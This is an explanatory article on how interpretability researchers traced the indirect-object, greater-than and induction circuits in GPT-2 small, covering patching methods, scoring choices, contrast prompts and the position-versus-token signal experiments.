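# From behaviour to circuits in the indirect-object, greater-than and induction studies

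## The three tasks and the tests used to explain them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. Much of the field's work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. Few of their abilities are simple enough to trace from the first word to the answer, but between 2021 and 2023 researchers made a detailed attempt to trace three that seemed to be.

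In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies the mechanism behind this in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Mary is the indirect object (IO), the two mentions of John are S1 and S2, and the final "to", where the model must answer, is END.

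The greater-than task uses the same model. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make a sensible ending. YY stands for the last two digits of the start year, here 32.

Induction is the continuation of a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. After a lone "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy", but after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained this ability using far smaller models with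 only one or two layers.

### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

An account of any of these tasks mixes three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence. A claim about behaviour concerns outputs, for example that GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A claim about the algorithm describes a procedure that would produce those outputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. A claim about implementation identifies which parts of the network carry out which step. The division goes back to David Marr's levels of analysis, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) both apply to neural networks. Marr's top level covers more than behaviour, since it also includes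 what the ideal solution to the problem would be.

Behaviour constrains the algorithm only loosely. The rules "discard the name that occurs twice" and "discard the subject of the last clause" both give Mary, and they agree on every other sentence of the same form. In the year task, two very different programs can also agree on every input. Hanna and colleagues used start years from 02 to 98, which makes 9,700 pairs when combined with all the endings from 00 to 99. One program could store a table of these pairs, with "yes" for the 4,753 where the ending is larger and "no" for the rest, and look up each answer without comparing any numbers. Another could store no answers and instead compare the tens digits, then the units digits if the tens digits tie, and answer "no" if both tie.

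| Ending offered after 1732 | Stored grid, row 32 | Digit-by-digit comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | no | 2 is less than 3: no |
| 32 | no | tens tie, units tie: no |
| 35 | yes | tens tie, 5 is more than 2: yes |
| 41 | yes | 4 is more than 3: yes |

The programs give the same answers in these four cells and in the other 9,696, so no prompt of this form can distinguish them, whatever nouns and centuries the experimenter tries. Measuring graded probabilities would not help, because the grid can store those as well as "yes" and "no". The programs differ in how they fail when damaged. Erasing row 32 of the grid leaves the answers for 33 intact, whereas disabling the tens-digit step of the comparison makes the answers wrong for almost every start year. An experimenter can see this difference only by interfering with the program while it runs.

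Real networks do vary in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that had learned modular addition (sums on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2) and found different algorithms for the same sums, with sharp switches between them as the networks' width and attention strength changed. In Elhage and colleagues' work on text, one-layer models behave like large look-up tables of three-token patterns, while two-layer models come closer to a program running an algorithm. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes an explicit two-stage comparison of numbers in a deeper language model than GPT-2 small, with causal evidence for its main steps. It is therefore plausible that GPT-2 small also makes a real comparison, but only tests on GPT-2 small can show whether it does.

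### The parts of the model

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's software splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the answer to a year prompt is a single token. Wang and colleagues also chose only names that are one token long. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, receives four-digit years as three digits followed by one, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that the model scored 0% on the same year prompts. The score reflects this mismatch of format and is weak evidence of whether the model can compare years.

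For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. The IOI studies mostly report the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

"Mary" is more probable than "John" when the logit difference is above zero. The ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference, so a logit difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20).

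All three studies concern transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It begins as a code for the token and its position. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it, and information stays there unless a later part actively cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at END into logits. That vector is therefore a plain sum:

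final vector = starting code + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

This makes it possible to estimate how much one part contributed to the logit of "Mary". The answer is approximate because a rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before the conversion. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads (*The price of knowing how a network computes*, 2026). Each layer also has one MLP, so there are 144 heads and 12 MLPs to consider. Head 7.9 is head 9 of layer 7, with both numbers counted from zero.

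An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It computes a vector called the query at the current position, and a vector called the key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight that position receives, and the weights sum to one. Separate parameters determine what the head copies, by extracting a third vector, the value, from each position and translating it into the head's output. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are independent. A head at END that copies names will raise the score of "Mary" if it attends to Mary and of "John" if it attends to John, so explaining the right answer requires explaining the head's attention as well as its copying.

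An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position and has no access to any other. In the year task, an MLP at the end of the sentence can therefore respond to the start year only if an attention head has first brought 32 to that position. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their small models and consider this a major weakness because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

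### Ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that researchers claim carries out one task. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's performance. They can also disable the circuit and check that performance collapses. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

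The simplest way to disable a part is to set its output to zero, which is called zero ablation. But zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose one number in a head's output is always near 5, rising to 6 for one name and falling to 4 for another. Later parts may depend on the number being near 5. Setting it to zero removes the information about the name, but also puts those later parts into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Mean ablation instead sets the number to its average, 5, which removes only the information about the name. Wang and colleagues adopted this method after zero ablation gave them noisy results.

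Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the task needs. They took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

Activation patching replaces a part's output with its output on another specific input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three runs of the model per experiment. For the Mary and John sentence, the first run could use the original and record the logit difference. The second would use a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John", and save the output of every part. The third would use the original again, with one head's output replaced by the saved one. The drop in logit difference from the first run to the third measures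 how much that head's response to the swap matters for the answer.

The two inputs differ in only one chosen way, so the experiment doesn't pick out parts of the model that only detect that the text is English or that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard this precision as the method's main advantage over ablation. It also limits the method to finding parts that respond to the chosen difference.

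What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying from the altered run into the original tests whether a part is necessary, and copying from the original into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. In a circuit where the answer requires both heads, restoring only one changes nothing, so both look useless. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing.

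### Path patching

Overwriting the output of head 7.9 affects the MLP in its own layer and every head and MLP in layers 8 to 11. If the logit difference falls, the experimenter still can't tell which of these components passed the effect on. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to identify them. Suppose the hypothesis is that head 7.9 influences the answer by changing where head 9.9 attends. The path to test then runs from the output of 7.9 to the query of 9.9, both at END, and testing it takes four runs.

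1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Do the same for a sentence with three unrelated names, say "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".
3. Run the original again, holding every head to its saved output from run 1, except that 7.9 gets its output from the Alice sentence. The MLPs compute as usual. Record the query that 9.9 would form under these conditions. Since the heads of layer 8 are frozen, the change can reach 9.9 only through the residual stream and the MLPs in between.
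4. Run the original a last time with nothing frozen, and overwrite only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one. Head 9.9 now distributes its attention according to the altered query, and layers 10 and 11 respond to whatever it outputs.

The experimenter compares the logit difference in run 4 with the untouched model's. If it is clearly lower in run 4, head 7.9 normally supplies the query of head 9.9 with something that depends on the names. A single pair of sentences could give a misleading result, so Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. To find a circuit, they repeated the test for every candidate head, starting from the logits and working backwards.

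Hanna and colleagues applied the method to MLPs as well as heads, with 1701 in place of the original start year. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths. A hypothesis in their version lists the paths that matter. Those paths receive the original input, all others receive a different one, and the score compares the resulting error with the error when every path receives the different input:

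proportion explained = 1 − (error under the hypothesis ÷ error with no path kept)

A score of 100% means the listed paths reproduce the measured behaviour exactly. A bad hypothesis can score below zero, because keeping the wrong paths may distort the behaviour more than keeping none.

These tests locate a computation but don't show what it computes, a limit that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include in their definition of localisation. A successful search for a circuit can therefore leave open whether the model uses a stored grid or compares digits. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuit might work internally as a look-up table, with heads delivering YY to MLPs that then upweight the years they have memorised as larger. Choosing between the two explanations requires further evidence about what each part of the circuit does with its input.

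How much further evidence a circuit explanation needs is an open question. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then enumerated its possible explanations. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed a strict test of causal match with the network's internal states. GPT-2 small is very different, and a network that has to perform many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. The number of explanations in the toy networks fell as the researchers trained them on more functions in parallel, up to four. But nobody can enumerate the circuits of GPT-2 small in the same way.

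## How the name and year prompts were chosen, scored and altered

Researchers can limit the number of competing explanations before they examine a model's internals, by choosing a task that a short rule already solves. While the IOI paper was still forthcoming, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the study, invited the public to suggest more such tasks for GPT-2 small in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*. A suitable task had to occur in the model's training text and have a simple heuristic that GPT-2 small followed. For IOI, the heuristic was to "fill in the name that appeared only once so far". Induction and acronym completion met the conditions best. IOI was less suitable because it is harder to pick out the sentences in the training text where it occurs.

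In a post accompanying their paper, the IOI researchers say they wanted a crisp, algorithmic task. They call this approach "streetlight interpretability" because it means studying only behaviours that are likely to be easy to explain. They expected a task with discrete steps to produce discrete components in the network, and a single circuit to perform most of the computation. They also warn that IOI is probably unrepresentative of how hard other behaviours are to explain. Hanna and colleagues, two of whom worked through a Redwood programme, likewise designed a simple problem for the year task, because GPT-2 small is poor at mathematics in general.

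This selection limits what the two studies can establish. A detailed account of IOI is good evidence that some behaviours of a real language model can be explained in detail, but only weak evidence about how many can. The fit between rule and outputs is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers would have passed over a task that no simple rule fitted. The fit is therefore partly a result of their choice and can't count as evidence about the inside of the model.

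A paper may present its steps in a different order from the one in which they were discovered. Wang and colleagues first give a rule that solves the task and then a circuit that they claim implements it, but their accompanying post introduces the same rule as a summary of what they had learned about the circuit. The public call for tasks contains a one-line version of the rule, but it was written after the investigation had begun. It is therefore unclear whether anyone had the full rule in mind before looking inside the model. Readers can still check how far the model's outputs alone support the rule.

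### Scoring the name sentences

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which they filled with 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Thirteen templates describe one person giving something to another. In the other two, two people have an argument and one then says something to the other. Every template exists in two name orders. For example, the correct completion is "Mary" both for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and for the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary". A model that always repeated the first name would therefore get only half the prompts right.

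Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%. The logit difference can still be high because it compares two names and ignores every other token. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35). If "Mary" has a probability of 49%, "John" has about 1.4%, and nearly half of the probability is left for other continuations such as "the" or "her". (Averages don't combine exactly in this way, but the proportions are about right.) Redwood's call for tasks likewise required only that the expected answer have a high enough probability, even if it was not the model's first choice.

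A stricter score gives a very different figure for the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's May 2026 audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts with the most likely token at each step. It counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name, and the model succeeded on 239 prompts, or 79.7%. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%. The two-name comparison counts this as a success because "Mary" is ahead of "John", but the audit counts it as a failure because the first word is "the". The model therefore did not necessarily confuse two people in the 61 failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their result is within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the earlier paper contains no first-word accuracy to compare it with.

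The audit also used other sentences, built from four templates, 29 names and eight objects. Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the keys were the gift, compared with 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects. The pattern held across five separately generated sets of prompts, with failure rates of 75% to 93% for the keys and overall accuracy between 79.7% and 85.7%.

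Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first suspected a clash of meanings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of features, many with readable labels. One feature, labelled as concerning cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. But removing it from the residual stream lowered accuracy on the keys prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was not causing the failures. It was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five sets. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that "the keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the car". The first-word rule would count "the" as a failure even if the model had correctly identified the recipient.

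Counts of actual errors, where the model prefers the wrong name, are much lower. In the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm tested every prompt that fits the original templates in one of the two name orders, about nine million, and found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them. The rates for the larger GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large were 0.044% and 0.064%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also compared only the two names, and GPT-2 small made 225 errors on the 26,000 prompts in one of its test sets, or 0.9%. Both GPT-2 small results are close to the 0.7% implied by the original paper.

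These errors are concentrated on particular names. When Lisa is the giver and Katie the recipient, ronakrm reports a mean logit difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model performs at about chance. With Lisa as the giver and anyone else as the recipient, the mean is about 1.8. The overall mean of 3.56 does not show this pattern. The IOI researchers noticed that the logit difference varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40%, and wrote that they had no good hypothesis for why.

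Averaging scores across prompts can also make an incomplete circuit look adequate. Zhang and colleagues took the published IOI circuit, mean-ablated all other heads, and compared its choice of name with the full model's on each prompt. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since only two names were available, the circuit usually gave the right name when GPT-2 small gave the wrong one. When they restored 63 omitted combinations of head and position, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on a separate test set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss elsewhere. Components outside the published circuit evidently contribute to the mistakes, and a score based on the mean logit difference gives researchers little reason to look for them.

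### Three rules that fit the name scores

The three-step rule of Wang and colleagues (list the names, drop any that occurs twice, output the one that remains) solves every prompt that the templates can produce, but so do other rules. The introduction of their paper words the rule differently, as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. A model following that version would have to keep track of grammar but not count. A model could also do without both by avoiding the most recent name and outputting the other one, since the last name before the gap is always the giver's.

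Outside the templates the three rules come apart, as the last two sentences in this table show.

| Prompt | Name that occurs once | Not the subject of the last clause | Not the most recent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, there was a drink from John for | Mary | no decision | Mary |
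| John was tired. When John and Mary reached the store, he gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | John |

An experimenter could therefore have made some progress in choosing between the rules without examining the model's internals. The paper reports no such test before the circuit analysis. Wang and colleagues did use two name orders from the start, which excludes rules based on a fixed position, such as "repeat the first name" or "repeat the second". Their only behavioural test that bears on the rules in the table, with sentences that repeat both names, comes after the circuit analysis and was motivated by it.

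GPT-2 small may not follow any one of these rules. Since the final vector is a sum, a part that detects repetition and a part that tracks the subject could both raise the score for "Mary" and lower the score for "John". The two parts would always agree on the template sentences, so we would expect their sum to reach a 99.3% success rate even if each part were unreliable alone. *An introduction to language model interpretability* similarly distinguishes the feature of text that a behaviour imitates from the approximation that the model carries out. For IOI, the feature is identifying a plausible indirect object, and the approximation is roughly looking for names without a duplicate. Prompts where the two give the same answer can't show where the approximation fails.

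Even if the outputs showed which rule a model follows, they wouldn't show how the model implements it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, which had 99% accuracy, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to the test task. In another, which had 97% accuracy, the smallest sufficient set had five heads. The two runs may well follow the same rule, so this isn't evidence of different algorithms. But it does mean that a circuit found in one copy of GPT-2 small describes that copy, and that a separately trained copy with similar scores may use different heads.

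### Scoring the year sentences

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, determined much of the year task's design. The template was "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and centuries (XX) from 11 to 17. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years into two tokens but keeps frequent ones whole, including multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. Because 1700 is always a single token in ordinary text, the token "17" is never followed by "00" there. A low probability for "00" after "17" could therefore reflect the tokenizer rather than a comparison of years.

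Hanna and colleagues excluded all start years that are single tokens. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt would have at least one right and one wrong answer in a form familiar to the model. YY therefore runs from 02 to 98. When the researchers left the final "17" out of the prompt, about 89% of the total probability still went to valid continuations.

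They scored the model with two measures. Writing p(y) for the probability of the two-digit ending y:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for all y above YY − sum of p(y) for all other y

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Suppose that after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives 88% of its probability to the endings 33 to 99, 6% to the endings 00 to 32, and 6% to tokens that aren't two-digit years. The probability difference is 88 − 6 = 82%. If 33 has 7% and 31 has 1%, the cutoff sharpness is 7 − 1 = 6%. These figures are invented but close to GPT-2 small's averages over 10,000 prompts, which were a probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3) and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2).

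The 81.7% score is the probability the model gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones, not an accuracy. Invalid years therefore received at most about 9% on average. The model's most likely ending was valid on 100% of prompts, and 98.6% of its five most likely endings were valid. Zhang and colleagues left the year task out of their study of errors because the model's first choice was never wrong.

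Hanna and colleagues added the second measure because a model can score perfectly on the first while ignoring the start year, for example by always answering 99. The table compares three imaginary models of this kind with GPT-2 small. The averages for the imaginary models weight every start year from 02 to 98 equally.

| Model | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness for 1732 | Average cutoff sharpness |
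|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 99 | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Spreads its probability evenly over all later years | 100% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Spreads it evenly over the next 16 years, or as many as remain | 100% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 81.7% | not reported | 6.0% |

The cutoff measure identifies the model that always answers 99. It is much less useful for distinguishing the second model, which treats all later years alike, from the third, which does not. That requires looking at the whole distribution. GPT-2 small's probabilities rise sharply just after YY, stay high for 15 to 20 years, and then fall. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text how long wars and dynasties usually last.

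Arithmetically, 1799 is as good an ending as 1740 for a war that began in 1732, but the model doesn't treat them equally. Its outputs therefore fit a comparison of two numbers combined with a sense of typical durations, but they also fit a rule that adds a small, plausible number of years to the start without comparing anything. Both would produce the sharp edge at YY, as would a stored table of which endings go with which start years. The researchers concluded from the scores that GPT-2 small "performs the greater-than operation" on this task. This is a fair description of the outputs, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the model contains a comparison step.

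### Choosing what to remove

Both studies also needed contrast prompts, which lack the information the task is thought to depend on. Ablation and patching with these prompts only detect parts of the model that respond to the chosen difference, so choosing a contrast prompt requires a hypothesis about what information matters.

For IOI, the contrasting prompts use three unrelated names, as in the earlier example where Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives a drink. Wang and colleagues call the set of these prompts the ABC distribution. An ABC prompt keeps the template but repeats no name, which removes any reason to prefer one of the first two names. The choice reflects a belief that the interesting parts of the model process the names and their repetition.

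A drop in the logit difference under this contrast does not show that the three-step rule is the right one, because the contrast also makes the rival rules fail. No name in the Alice sentence occurs twice, so removing duplicates leaves three candidates. Avoiding either the subject of the last clause or the most recent name rules out only Carol, which leaves Alice and Bob. A head that helps carry out any of these rules could therefore look important. To tell the rules apart, the experimenter would need contrasts that break one rule and leave the others working.

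The other contrast, in which Mary gives John the drink, changes which name is repeated, but both sentences still repeat a name. A head that signalled only that a name was repeated would give the same output on both, so patching it would have no effect, even though the head might be essential to the task.

The IOI researchers ran into a version of this problem. In early experiments, they ablated the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, the two groups they later concluded detect the repeated name, by setting each head to its average over ordinary IOI prompts. This made little difference, so the heads looked unnecessary. But the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, and the rest of the network could use it. For example, if a head writes 1 when it finds a repetition and 0 when it doesn't, its average over ordinary IOI prompts is 1, so replacing its output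 with that average changes nothing. The same head's average over ABC prompts is 0, so ablating with that average removes the signal as intended.

The false result looked like a true one, and more data would not have corrected it, because a larger sample of IOI prompts has the same average. The ablation measured how much the task depends on variation in the head's output from one IOI prompt to the next, but the researchers wanted to know how much it depends on the output as a whole.

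For the year task, the contrast input has a start year ending in 01. Hanna and colleagues hypothesised that components use YY, the last two digits of the original start year, as a lower limit and boost all years above it. On the contrast input, such a component would boost all years above 01, so patching its output from there into the original run should give probability to endings that are too early.

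The contrast is therefore much stronger for late start years than for early ones. With 1732, the patched component wrongly favours the 31 endings from 02 to 32. With 1798 it wrongly favours 97 endings, and with 1702 only one. A component that matters equally for all start years will seem to matter far more for the late ones, and an average over start years mixes the component's importance with the strength of the contrast.

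The contrast is also not neutral because the attention heads that bring the start year to the end of the sentence attend less to 01 than to most other values. When Hanna and colleagues gave the altered input only to the parts that determine where these heads attend, performance fell by 15% compared with their partial circuit. So the 01 prompt changes both the year and how much these heads attend to it. A randomly chosen start year would not always push in the same direction, but it would sometimes be later than the original, which would make the damage harder to interpret.

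### IOI as a test for automated researchers

Because the IOI circuit has a detailed published explanation, it has become a test for AI systems that do interpretability research, but it is now a doubtful test because models may have memorised that explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits, including those for IOI and greater-than. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component does, and its descriptions came fairly close to those of human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number, with their functions. GPT-5, which judged how well the descriptions matched, also showed signs of having memorised the answer.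 The problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude's analysis never mentioned that the task was familiar and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary. To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, which memory alone would not explain. Below that level it hardly fell, which could mean either that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still read the results through the noise. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

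## How GPT-2 small marks the repeated name

GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences as if it had detected that one name occurs twice. Its outputs suggest this but don't prove it, since a model that always avoided the most recent name would give the same answers. Wang and colleagues found this detection inside the model. They also found that the model passes on the result mainly as a position in the sentence and much less as a name, which its behaviour had not suggested.

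In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model can detect the repetition no earlier than S2, the second "John". It can't do so at S1, the first "John", because attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens. The model answers at END, four tokens after S2, so some head must also carry the result from S2 to END. Wang and colleagues identified heads for both steps. They worked backwards from the answer, but the steps are easier to follow in the order the model computes them.

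### The heads that detect the repetition and pass it on

Two heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate token heads and hypothesise that they copy the position of the earlier occurrence to S2. To test whether these heads respond to any repeated token, not only names, the researchers gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. They measured how strongly each head attended from each token in the second half to its earlier copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked among the top three of the model's 144 heads.

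Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token after S1, which is "went" in the example. This is how induction heads behave. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. Both heads rely on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token and so leave information about "John" at "went", where an induction head at the second "John" can match it. On the random sequences, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the earlier copy, and among the twenty that most raised the correct next token's score.

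By the usual test, these are induction heads, but their usual prediction doesn't help in an IOI sentence. After the second "John", they would predict "went", whereas the task requires a different name four tokens later. If these heads contribute to the answer, later parts of the model must be using their output for something else.

The step from S2 to END depends mainly on four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads. On average, 51% of their attention from END goes to S2. Their output at END affects the queries of the name mover heads, later heads that copy a name into the answer. When the researchers used path patching to replace this influence with its value on ABC sentences, which contain three unrelated names, the name mover heads attended more to S1 and less to Mary. The S-inhibition heads therefore normally change the queries so that they match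 the subject less well.

Wang and colleagues describe the induction heads as performing the same role as the duplicate token heads in a different way. Neither group is enough on its own, however. With everything outside the circuit already ablated, they knocked out one group of heads at a time. The logit difference fell from over 2.5 for the complete circuit to 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads, and 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads. The test doesn't show how the duplicate token and induction heads share their role, because heads in the first layer can influence almost everything that follows.

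Three of the knocked-out heads had less regular attention: 0.10 in the duplicate token group, and 5.8 and 5.9 in the induction group. They mostly affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, which help determine where those heads attend. Wang and colleagues suspect the three heads amplify the signal from the other detectors. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 had the opposite effect on the same path and lowered the logit difference, for reasons that remain unexplained.

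The measured importance of the induction heads depends heavily on the contrast prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compared the ABC prompts with a contrast that replaces names symmetrically. With the symmetric contrast, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 heads, even head 5.5, which ranked second with the ABC prompts. The induction heads contribute almost entirely through interactions with other components, which the symmetric contrast barely measures.

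### A name or a position

The S-inhibition heads could lower attention to the subject in two ways. They could write a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, so that the name mover heads attend less to any "John". Or they could write a position signal, which identifies where S1 is, so that the name mover heads attend less to the second of the two names, whatever it is.

Ordinary IOI prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, however many are used, because the name and position signals agree in all of them. When John is the repeated name, S1 is the second name if the sentence begins "When Mary and John" and the first name if it begins "When John and Mary". Both signals count against John in either case. GPT-2 small answers "Mary" both times, as it would if it computed the position separately for each sentence.

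The position and token signals can disagree only if the output of the S-inhibition heads comes from a different sentence. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on another sentence. They built the other sentences using three changes: giving both people random new names, swapping the order of the first two names, and making the recipient the giver. Combining these changes produces six datasets, in which the position signal is original or inverted and the token signal is original, random or inverted. The table gives an example of each. The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the original sentence.

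| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
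| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The third and fourth rows matter most because the token and position signals conflict there, and the position signal outweighs the token signal in both. In the third row, the replacement output comes from a sentence whose repeated name, Mary, is in second place. The second name in the model's actual input is John, so the token signal counts against Mary and the position signal against John. The model still scores "Mary" higher, by 1.77. In the fourth row, the token signal counts against John and the position signal against Mary, and the model scores "John" higher, by 0.99.

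Wang and colleagues summarise the six results in a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

In the formula, position is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted. Token is 1 if the token signal is original, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is inverted. With both signals original, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, compared with a measured 3.55. With only the token signal inverted, it gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, compared with a measured 1.77, which is its largest error. With only the position signal inverted, it gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99. The researchers report an average error of 7% of the baseline logit difference.

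The formula treats the two signals as additive, and the data support this. Inverting the position lowers the logit difference by similar amounts whatever the token signal: 4.54 when it is original, 4.41 when it is random and 4.93 when it is inverted. Every measured value is higher than the formula predicts, and adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average error to about 3%. This constant could reflect a small preference for "Mary" that reaches the output by other routes, since the rest of the model still processes the original sentence.

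Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, using their own IOI prompts and leaving out the random-name condition. Their best fit was 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × token. Position again has more than twice the weight of token, and the constant is now close to zero. In their appendix, they write that one of the name swaps inverts only the token signal, although the same swap inverts both signals in the original study. If they had labelled their data that way, the fitted weight for position would have been close to zero, so the mistake is probably only in the description.

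### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads write the position of S1 at END, but they attend to S2 rather than S1, so something must already have stored the position at S2. The duplicate token heads and induction heads are the obvious candidates, because where they attend from S2 depends on where S1 is.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the output of both groups together. Output from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had an effect less than 8% as large as that drop. The two groups therefore supply nearly all of the position signal, and any information they carry about the name makes little difference to the answer.

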